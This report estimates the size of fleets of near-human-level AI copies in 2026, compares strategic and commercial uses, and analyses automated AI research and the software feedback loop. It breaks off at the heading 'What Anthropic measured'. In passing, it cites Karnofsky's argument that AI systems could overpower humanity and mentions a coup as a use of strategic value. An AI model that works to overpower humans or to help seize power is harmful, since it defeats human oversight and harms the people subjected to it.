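# Priority uses of early human-level AI in war, industry and research

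## What is a fleet of human-level AI systems, and how large would it be?

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do roughly any task a skilled person can do at a computer, such as writing software, analysing data, drafting a contract or planning an army's supplies. Whoever builds one first can run many copies, but the number is limited because each copy occupies expensive chips. The owner therefore has to decide what the copies do first. They could research better AI, work for paying customers, do science, attack or defend computer networks, plan military operations and steer drones, or design and direct factories and mines.

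The definition covers only work done at a computer. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagined a system without a body that can do whatever a person working remotely could do. Ethan Mollick uses a similar test in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) and points out that it omits physical work, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. A human-level system could draw up the plans for a factory, but people or robots would still have to build it.

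A fleet is all the copies of human-level AI systems that one company or state can run at the same time. A firm that wants another human engineer has to find someone who spent two decades growing up and studying, whereas an AI developer pays for training once and gets a file of numbers that any sufficiently large set of chips can run. After that, the number of copies depends on inference compute, the computing power used to run trained systems. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, which nobody can do with the human population.

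### Counting the copies

Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. That gives a simple way to size a fleet:

copies = tokens per second the chips can produce ÷ tokens per second one worker-equivalent needs

The denominator is harder to estimate. Epoch AI tried two methods. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8 a second. The second counts the tokens a model uses to finish a task. On software tasks that take a person an hour, timed by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 28 to 280 for each second of human work. The second method is the better guide to a working fleet because it includes the model's false starts, and 100 tokens per second is near the middle of its range. No single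 figure fits every task, though. 01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that an AI worker produces code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person but clicks through ordinary desktop software no faster than a person does.

The upper half depends on how chips generate text. They first read the whole input in parallel, at a rate limited by the speed of their arithmetic. Then they write the answer one token at a time, and for every token they fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with a stored record of everything read so far. Each fetch of the parameters serves every user whose request the chips are handling at that moment. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips therefore produces more total output as more users join, up to about 870 at once for short requests, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).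 With 25,000 tokens of context per request, which is typical of coding agents, the gains stop at about 130 users.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, could generate on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The total was 20 billion if requests were short, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens of context, and 500 million at 128,000.

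*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much computing power individual AI companies had available at the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak rate of 8-bit operations. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and about 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The range for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, so ranking OpenAI above DeepMind is close to a guess.

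Chip makers had by then sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of this working supply at 10 to 15 per cent, and the five companies' combined share at probably under half. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers and social media recommender systems. Computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the United States 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and China about 10 per cent.

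At the end of 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference. If it had used the whole inference half, 870,000 H100-equivalents, to run a fleet and served no one else, the fleet's size would have depended on how fast the chips could generate tokens. GB200 and GB300 chips made up roughly 40 per cent of world supply, or 8 million H100-equivalents, and could generate 6 billion tokens per second at medium context, or 750 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, OpenAI's inference half would have generated about 650 million tokens per second, enough for 6.5 million workers at 100 tokens per second each.

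| Case | Tokens per second available | Tokens per second per worker | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 25,000 tokens of context | 650 million | 100 | 6.5 million |
| Short requests, 8,000 tokens | 2.2 billion | 100 | 22 million |
| Long requests, 128,000 tokens | 54 million | 100 | 540,000 |
| Each token costs ten times as much | 65 million | 100 | 650,000 |
| Each token costs a tenth as much | 6.5 billion | 100 | 65 million |
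| Each copy works ten times as fast | 650 million at most | 1,000 | 650,000 at most |

Working around the clock, 6.5 million copies would put in as many hours as nearly 20 million people working eight-hour days. In October 2025, Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It reached this figure by dividing a full day's tokens by one eight-hour workday's worth.

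OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected about the same growth in 2026, which would raise the base case to about 26 million. But the best models cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, while Kimi's developer charges $4. If half of Anthropic's price is margin, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's models, Claude costs about five times as much to run as Kimi, and the fleet shrinks back to around 5 million. That is a reasonable central figure for a leading company in December 2026, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

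Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a system that is ten times too expensive to run widely would become affordable in about eleven months.

Running more agents on the same chips raises total output but slows each agent down. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that counts how many coding agents a set of chips can run with each agent at a fixed speed. The number depends heavily on the chip generation. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt of chip power for Nvidia's GB300 racks, with each agent running at 20 tokens per second, which is about twenty times the figure for the older H200.

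An owner can instead run fewer, faster copies. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price per token. If the price is proportional to the chip time used, a fleet switched to the fast setting would have a fifth as many copies and do half as much work in total, but would finish each job in 40 per cent of the time. The fast setting makes sense for urgent work, but very little sense if the owner only wants to get as much work done as possible.

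### Karnofsky's estimate of 2022

Karnofsky had made a much larger estimate in 2022, as one step in an argument about whether AI systems could overpower humanity. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power needed for AI that could transform the economy. Karnofsky supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The developer could then use the computing power from training to run copies of the system. Another 10^30 operations would provide 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

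Karnofsky's assumption about the compute needed to run a model has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a worker-equivalent at 100 tokens per second needs between 10^13 and 6 × 10^13 operations per second, a little under Karnofsky's figure. His assumption about training compute has held up poorly. Epoch AI puts the largest training run publicly known in mid-2026 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, 2,000 times smaller than the 10^30 he assumed. Even if such runs grow fivefold a year, they will take nearly five years to reach 10^30. Applying Karnofsky's method to the mid-2026 run gives about 160,000 copies running for a year.

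This calculation also gives too few systems, because the compute available to run them now depends less on the compute used to train them. In late 2025 OpenAI's inference chips alone could perform about 10^25 operations a day, which over a year is seven times the largest known training run. A developer with hundreds of millions of customers already has a large stock of chips for serving them, and this stock now determines the size of the fleet. Karnofsky noted that a later arrival would make the numbers larger. By the same reasoning, an earlier arrival makes them smaller, and systems close to human level have come about ten years before Karnofsky's date.

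### How close the systems of late 2026 are

The newsletter Latent Space reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said artificial general intelligence had arrived. Two months later, Mollick's verdict on Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost". According to Mollick, the system does expert work across a wide range but falls well short of people on some part of a task, in places that are hard to predict. The remaining failures, in this account, are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

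Epoch AI has tested this by giving models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marking the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from the developers of those two, and none met the employee standard. The tasks are a narrow sample of office work because they come from one small research organisation, but they are real, and the markers knew what good work looked like.

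AI systems are also still slow at operating ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes.

A copy that satisfies two thirds of the requirements is worth less than two thirds of an employee, because somebody has to find and fix the missing third. The count of 5 million is nearly right for work that a program can check automatically, but when a person has to judge the result, the number of available reviewers may limit the fleet long before the number of chips does.

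### Why the owner must choose

Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which agents with long contexts depend on heavily.

Demand has grown faster still. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year. It also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. At the longest contexts, the chips in Epoch AI's estimate could supply only 500 million. As demand strained supply, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak times and agreed to pay its competitor xAI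 up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $30 billion in January and $105 billion in August.

Falling costs will probably end the shortage for any fixed level of performance, and everyday users can move to smaller models that match last year's best. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. But the shortage is in the newest and most capable systems, and a fleet of human-level AI would consist of those.

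Employers would have a strong incentive to use them. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do debugging for $1 to $10 that would take an engineer an hour and earn them $50 to $100. At a similar discount, employers could find work for far more than 5 million copies, in a world with about 5 billion people of working age. Yet the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people, so 5 million copies would outnumber their staff 500 to one. A fleet of this size could supply abundant labor to almost any single line of work its owner chose, but would be far too small to cover them all.

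## How does strategic value differ from commercial value?

The commercial value of a use of AI is what it earns the owner of the systems after costs. Its strategic value is how far it improves the owner's lasting position relative to rivals, whether or not anyone pays for it. An owner whose fleet cannot do everything at once can rank uses by either measure. Ten thousand copies that draft contracts for law firms have commercial value but hardly any strategic value, because the firms could buy much the same service from a competitor next month. Ten thousand copies that search the owner's own network for security flaws that would let a rival steal its models earn nothing, but may protect everything else the company has.

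Both strategic and commercial value have to be weighed against opportunity cost, the value of the best other use given up when computing power goes to a task. Older software businesses could mostly ignore opportunity cost because serving one more user cost them almost nothing. *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that AI companies have to take it into account. Their chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so the owners run them all the time, and giving the chips one job means taking them off another.

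Early in 2026, Microsoft gave investors an unusually clear account of how it allocated scarce chips, after growth at its cloud business, Azure, fell short of their expectations. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said new chips went first to Microsoft's own applications, then to research and product development, and that Azure's customers got the remainder. If Azure had received every chip installed over the previous two quarters, its growth would have passed 40 per cent. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended the order on commercial grounds, saying that Microsoft's own products had higher margins and brought in more over a customer's lifetime. Higher spending has not yet removed the need for such choices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, still too little to meet demand.

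### Where the two values part

Some benefits reach people whom the owner cannot charge. If an AI fleet repairs flaws in a free program that banks, hospitals and power stations use, everyone who runs the program is safer, but hardly any of them will pay, so the commercial value is close to zero. A government that has to defend those banks and hospitals would put the strategic value much higher.

Some strategic gains matter only relative to a rival. A longer-range radar gives no added advantage if the other side's aircraft have become harder to detect by the same amount, whereas a better translation service helps its customers whatever competitors sell. Revenue is a bad measure of these relative gains, because a profitable sale can weaken the seller if the buyer is a rival or passes the product to one.

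Time matters too, because some gains compound. Contract drafting brings in fees only for the month it is done, while a month of research that makes the fleet more efficient raises the output of all its later work, including later research. When AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems then do more of the same research, they create a software feedback loop. An owner who looks only at this quarter's income will put too little into that research.

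Finally, a price is a good guide to value only when several buyers compete. In most countries the armed forces are the only lawful customer for a system that plans missile strikes, so the seller has to accept roughly what they offer. Some uses have no lawful buyer. Customers don't pay a company to guard its own models, and nobody can lawfully buy help with a coup, though a coup would greatly strengthen the position of whoever carried it out.

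### An invented example

A company that rented out a million AI chips at $3 per chip-hour would earn $2.16 billion in a 30-day month (720 hours). That price is the top of the $1.50 to $3.00 range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses to estimate the cost of computing time in 2025.

The company now moves a tenth of its chips to research on efficiency. Each month the research raises the output of the whole fleet by 2 per cent, starting with the first month, and customers go on paying the same price for the same amount of work. Income in month *t*, in billions of dollars, is then

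income = 2.16 × 0.9 × 1.02^t

| Month | Income with research ($ million) | Compared with $2,160 million | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,983 | −177 | −177 |
| 3 | 2,063 | −97 | −412 |
| 5 | 2,146 | −14 | −481 |
| 6 | 2,189 | +29 | −452 |
| 9 | 2,323 | +163 | −98 |
| 10 | 2,370 | +210 | +112 |
| 12 | 2,465 | +305 | +675 |
| 24 | 3,127 | +967 | +8,483 |

The company's monthly earnings return to their starting level in the sixth month, and it recoups its cumulative loss in the tenth. By the end of the second year it earns 45 per cent more per month than it did at the start. So far, strategic and commercial value do not conflict. Research is the better investment for anyone who can wait ten months, but a bad one for a company whose lenders want their money in six.

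The weak point of the example is its assumption that prices stay constant. If every competitor makes the same gains and the price of a given amount of work falls proportionally, the company's income stays at $1.94 billion permanently, a tenth below where it began. Skipping the research would still have been a mistake, because the company's output would have stayed flat while prices fell, and from the sixth month it would have earned less than $1.94 billion. Under competition, the company has to do the research just to stay in business, and its customers get the gains.

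The company would not want to move all of its chips, because research has diminishing returns. The most promising ideas get tried first, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose that four times as many chips only double the monthly gain:

monthly gain = 2% × √(research share ÷ 10%)

With a tenth of the fleet in research, the gain is still 2 per cent a month, but with 40 per cent it is only 4 per cent. Sales have diminishing returns as well, since a sensible company turns away its lowest-paying customers first, and each further chip it withdraws costs it more than the last. The owner therefore splits the fleet so that one more chip would be worth the same in research as in sales. The best split depends heavily on how far ahead the owner is looking. Total income over one year is now highest if about 4 per cent of the chips do research. Over two years the best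 share is about 13 per cent, and over three years about 25 per cent.

The calculation changes again when there is a rival. Suppose two states each control such a fleet and each fears that the other will use it in a conflict. State A puts 13 per cent into research, the share that earns the most money over two years, and State B puts in 40 per cent. A earns $60.5 billion over the period and B earns $52.7 billion, but by the end B's chips do 2.56 times as much work as at the start, while A's do 1.72 times as much. B's fleet is then 49 per cent more productive than A's with the same number of chips. Giving up $7.8 billion for this would be an error for a company in an ordinary market, but a state that expects a confrontation in two years might think it worth the money.

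State A can respond by spending its extra money on more chips. At $3 an hour, $7.8 billion rents nearly 300,000 chips for a year, which would cut B's lead from 49 per cent to about 15 per cent. So as long as chips are for sale, A can buy much of what B gained through research. Strategic and commercial value differ most when money cannot buy more computing power, because of a shortage or because a government has blocked the sale. If both states choose 40 per cent, neither gains on the other and both are poorer than they might have been.

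### Four markets for a fleet

In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) divide the market for AI into businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's own internal use. For each, they ask whether the customers have reasons of their own to demand safe and secure systems. If so, developers seeking profit will do some of the security work that a government would otherwise have to do. The paper, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of confidential interviews with companies, investors and officials. Its conclusions are mostly predictions from incentives, and nobody has yet measured which market produces the safest systems.

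People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest market for AI. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from them, and OpenAI has told investors that they will provide about 40 per cent of its revenue by 2030. Businesses are cautious buyers. A power company whose AI system causes a blackout faces lawsuits and a ruined reputation, and its IT department will watch the system for odd behaviour, so developers have some reason to compete on reliability. The same caution keeps the market small. When Gertz and Kilcrease wrote, only 18 per cent of American businesses used AI for any business function, according to Census Bureau surveys, and some large insurers had begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies. Buyers also find it hard to tell which product is safer, because developers publish their test results in different formats and mainly for other engineers.

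Consumers give developers much weaker reasons to be careful. A person may worry that a chatbot will leak their private messages, but they have little reason to worry about its effect on computer security in general. Income in this market comes from advertising and small subscriptions, which reward products for attracting many users and holding their attention. Serving consumers can also be a poor use of scarce chips. Gertz and Kilcrease cite Sora, OpenAI's video generation app, which became a viral hit and then failed because its computing costs exceeded what it could earn. Stratechery similarly argues that ChatGPT's enormous audience ties up chips that businesses would pay more to use for agents. Meta gives up much less by serving consumers because it has no cloud business that needs those chips and already sells advertising at scale.

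Governments are likely to be even more cautious than businesses, especially in military work, where unpredictable behaviour can kill people. They would also bear more of the harm from a catastrophe than any other customer, and the safety standards they write into contracts can spread to the rest of the industry. But a government, unlike other customers, has an army and a police force, and it can press a developer to remove limits on how its systems may be used. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a contract dispute over this in the spring of 2026. Many governments outside the United States also want "sovereign AI", meaning data centres and models under their own control. Strategic value directly affects what these governments buy, since they may pay more or accept a weaker model to avoid depending on American suppliers.

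Internal use covers everything a developer does with its systems apart from selling access to them, including building the next model, targeting advertisements, trading shares and designing drugs. No outside customer examines a system used only internally. The developer may also build weaker safeguards because it assumes the system will never be released, and so be unprepared if someone leaks it. Gertz and Kilcrease imagine a biotechnology company that automates its biological research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. However, a system with few users offers few opportunities for deliberate misuse.

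Sales to businesses and consumers appear in a company's accounts, where outsiders can count them. Most of the strategic value comes from internal use and military work, which are harder to see. Anyone judging how much strategic value a developer is pursuing has to start from its spending on computing power.

### How companies divide their computing power

OpenAI's spending is best documented for 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that it spent about $5 billion that year on research compute, the computing power used for experiments, data generation and training new AI systems. About a tenth of that, $500 million, went on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Epoch AI estimates that research took a larger share of OpenAI's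 computing power in 2024 than in 2025, when it took roughly half.

Epoch AI has also compiled spending figures for Anthropic and for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company and period | Research compute ($ million) | Inference compute ($ million) | Research share | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
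|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% | $0.91 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% | $2.68 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% | $6.78 |

The Anthropic row is the least certain because it relies on press reports of the company's year-end projections. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent.

The Chinese companies in the table may have spent a larger share of their budgets on research because they had few customers, which is a simpler explanation than greater concern for their long-term position. Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million do, so research dominates the budget of any developer with small sales. The Chinese figures also offer a little evidence about copying. A company behind the leaders can learn from them which ideas work, so it should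 need fewer experiments and put more of its research compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, at 23 per cent, but Z.ai's share was 12 per cent, close to OpenAI's 10. Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from only three companies.

The newest figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before its planned public share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year. In the first half of 2025, the company spent $2.334 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in only $1.163 billion. Its computing and infrastructure costs therefore fell from $2.01 to 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. The improvement may have stopped in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that quarter's bill at nearly $10 billion,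 and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion, so the cost was almost 60 cents for each dollar.

These totals all combine research with serving customers, but they still support some inferences. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference alone would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the company's entire computing bill, so serving customers must have become a good deal cheaper relative to revenue. Research spending has probably risen. For it to have fallen below the average half-year of 2025, its share of the bill would have had to drop from 60 per cent to less than 23 per cent, and there is no public evidence of so sharp a change.

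Dividing computing power into research and inference is also becoming less informative. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers was doubling roughly every month, measured at the prices customers pay. Those agents run on inference compute but produce research, so outsiders cannot tell from growth in inference whether the company is serving more customers or giving its own staff more help. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the leading companies would move computing power away from outside customers and towards automating their own research. OpenAI's overall split moved in the opposite direction between 2024 and 2025. The surge in its researchers' use of agents fits the forecast, but a doubling rate measured over a short period is weak evidence of how large the total has become.

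Even an owner who wanted to move all its computing power into research could not do so immediately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may have no power to reassign those chips. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its three main cloud suppliers compete with it and could put their own needs first. To depend on them less, Anthropic had begun around the end of September 2026 to lease its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. The leases give it more control over how the chips are used, and it also expects them to save money in the long run.

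### Would an owner keep its best systems?

Some observers expect developers to stop selling their most capable systems. The clearest reason is that some advantages shrink when shared. Gertz and Kilcrease describe a developer whose model can pick shares. If it sells the model's forecasts, buyers trade on them, prices move to the forecast levels, and little profit is left for anyone. The developer would earn more by trading on the forecasts itself. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, began as a side project of a trading firm.

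Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter article from July 2026, extends the argument to software in general. A developer far ahead of everyone else can sell access to its models at a high markup. Once half a dozen developers have equally capable models, access is cheap and the profit comes from products built on the models. Between these two cases, a developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors cannot match with older ones. The article places OpenAI and Anthropic in that middle position.

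Selling access also helps rivals catch up. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each exchange earned Anthropic at most a small fee and gave a competitor training material that would otherwise have taken much longer to produce. Models can also be valuable to their developer through a software feedback loop, in which they help build better models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this loop its core business plan, and as expecting the company to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that is right, Anthropic gains more from using a new Claude model itself than any customer does.

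Most of what customers buy stays just as useful to them when others have it too. A company that uses Claude to fix its billing software, for example, loses nothing when another company does the same. Selling access doesn't use up the model either, since the developer and its customers can use the same model at the same time. Only the chips are scarce, and their owner can reserve as many as it likes and rent out the rest.

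A withheld model also loses its value quickly. Gertz and Kilcrease note that within a few months of a leading model's release, a competitor usually releases a better one and someone else gives away one that is about as good. Even in cyber capabilities, where secrecy might be expected to matter most, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that freely downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones. That is enough time to build a product or find a batch of software flaws, but it gives little basis for a lasting monopoly.

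Forlini counts between $542 billion and $567 billion in Anthropic's commitments for future computing power, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The leading developers' building plans cost far more than their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and may exceed what they can raise from investors. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that models no more than six months old produce over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Applied to third-quarter revenue, that share is more than $13 billion. A developer that withheld its new models would lose some customers to competitors, while others would settle for an older model. Big Technology concedes this, and adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea of withholding models. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," Altman said of the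 company's best AI. OpenAI needs customers, so the remark is weak evidence of what it would do if its incentives changed.

The closest thing to a real test came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release. The company said Mythos was dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave a limited group of companies access so they could repair their systems first. Stratechery supported using the model for defence but thought the decision also suited Anthropic commercially. Anthropic was already short of chips, and customers were complaining that it had quietly made Claude worse. Releasing Mythos to subscribers on flat monthly fees would have deepened the shortage. Restricting it to a few companies able and willing to pay a lot avoided that and also made distillation harder.

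Restricting access served both safety and profit, so the episode doesn't show which of them drove the decision. Either way, it is poor evidence of hoarding. A developer that wanted to keep the advantage for itself would have shut everyone out, but Anthropic gave outside companies access to the model from the start and was selling Fable 5.2 to the public by November. The case does show that a leading developer will limit who can use its best system, and forgo some sales, when it has several reasons to do so.

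Anthropic also has more legal freedom to do this than an ordinary company because it is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This permits them to turn down revenue but does not provide another source of money.

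Anthropic can afford to hold a model back for some months, or to sell it only to chosen customers, but it cannot go without sales indefinitely. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. If it stopped selling anything and had no other costs, the cash would cover its computing bills for a little over a year. Google and Meta, which earn their money from advertising, could go without AI sales for much longer, and a government that paid for its AI fleet out of taxes would not need customers.

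## Would AI research be the first large use?

Leading developers already use about half their computing power for research, most of it on experiments that their human staff design. Copies of a human-level AI could join or replace those staff. A developer has good reason to try this before almost any other use, though the number of copies that would be useful depends on how many experiments it can run.

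AI research is almost entirely computer work. Researchers read papers, write code, start training runs and study the results, none of which requires a laboratory, a building permit or a shipment of parts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, observes that engineers increasingly have AI systems write code, write the tests for it and check it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also cites METR's measure of the longest software tasks that models complete half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a person, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by early 2026.

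A developer can also use its own model for research without finding a buyer, negotiating a contract or satisfying an insurer, and its staff can start before the public gets access. A mistake by the model usually wastes an experiment rather than leading to a lawsuit. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives every company an incentive to take people out of the process.

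Many results are quick to test. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants know within half an hour whether an idea works. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case in which an AI system called TTT-Discover rewrote a small program that runs one operation of the protein model AlphaFold on a chip. The new version beat the best human ones by more than 15 per cent. Expert engineers found that it used much the same strategy as the best people but executed it better. But the deepest gains in the speedrun came from people. One was Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Ease of testing therefore gives AI the greatest advantage in refining known approaches.

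### How the software feedback loop works

Unlike other uses of a fleet, which produce something for somebody else, AI research can enlarge the fleet. Suppose the copies discover a way to generate text with half as much chip time. Once the company installs it, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If the company assigns the additional copies to research, its research department has twice the labour. With more labour, it should find the next improvement sooner, and that improvement enlarges the department again.

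Better training methods feed back more slowly because they don't make any copy more capable until the company has trained and tested a new model, which can take months. A loop that relied on them alone would move in steps, with a pause between generations of models.

The loop speeds up only if the larger workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the work. Because research has diminishing returns, each doubling of the fleet's efficiency takes more of it than the one before. Hence

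time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × (growth in work needed ÷ growth in research speed)

Suppose the last doubling took 12 months, and twice as many copies make research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling needs 1.3 times as much work as the last, the next three take 10.4, 9.0 and 7.8 months. The intervals keep shrinking, and progress becomes explosive until it reaches some limit that the formula leaves out. If each doubling needs 1.8 times as much work, the next three take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months. The company still benefits from its AI researchers, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

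Experts disagree widely about which case is closer to the truth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one camp that expects the loop to compress several years of progress into one. The other camp accepts that AI would speed up research, but expects that new ideas will become harder to find or that a shortage of computing power will prevent runaway progress. Measurements of past progress are too poor to settle the matter. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

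### Are experiments a bottleneck?

The main objection to the loop is that labour is only one input to AI research. An idea for a better training method is worth little until somebody has tested it, and tests use research compute. If a company doubles its researchers but not its chips, the researchers will spend more of their time waiting to run tests.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

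progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas formula. "Progress" here is the speed at which AI software improves, and all three quantities start at 1. Quadrupling labour while research compute stays fixed multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Under this formula, adding labour increases progress without limit, because researchers can always substitute thought for experiments to some extent. For example, they might study old results more closely or catch a bug before it ruins a run.

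Substitution may be harder than that. Economists measure it by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula and lower when two inputs are complements, like cooks and stoves. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, the formula becomes

progress = (0.5 × labour^−0.43 + 0.5 × research compute^−0.43)^−2.33

If research compute stays fixed at 1, the labour term shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, and progress approaches 0.5^−2.33, or about 5. Even a billion perfect researchers could therefore speed up progress only about fivefold without more chips.

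| Labour, with research compute fixed | Progress, Cobb-Douglas | Progress, complements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 3.7 |
| 500 times | 30.5 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 5.0 |

The two formulas give similar answers for small increases in labour, so even good data from 2026 would barely distinguish them. But for a whole fleet of 5 million copies, about 500 times the leading companies' staff, one formula gives a result seven times as large as the other.

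A company can ease the bottleneck by giving research more chips. In both formulas, quadrupling both labour and research compute quadruples progress. But the company has to divert those chips from serving customers or buy new ones, so the bottleneck makes automated research expensive even when the AI labour is nearly free.

It can also try to learn more from each chip-hour by testing ideas on small models, but the history of the field is discouraging. Epoch AI reports evidence that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from a handful of changes that work much better at large scale than at small scale. Experiments on small models would underestimate such changes or miss them. Better data may account for much of the rest of the gain, and a fleet could probably help a lot there, since preparing data involves a lot of reading, sorting and writing.

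### What Anthropic measured

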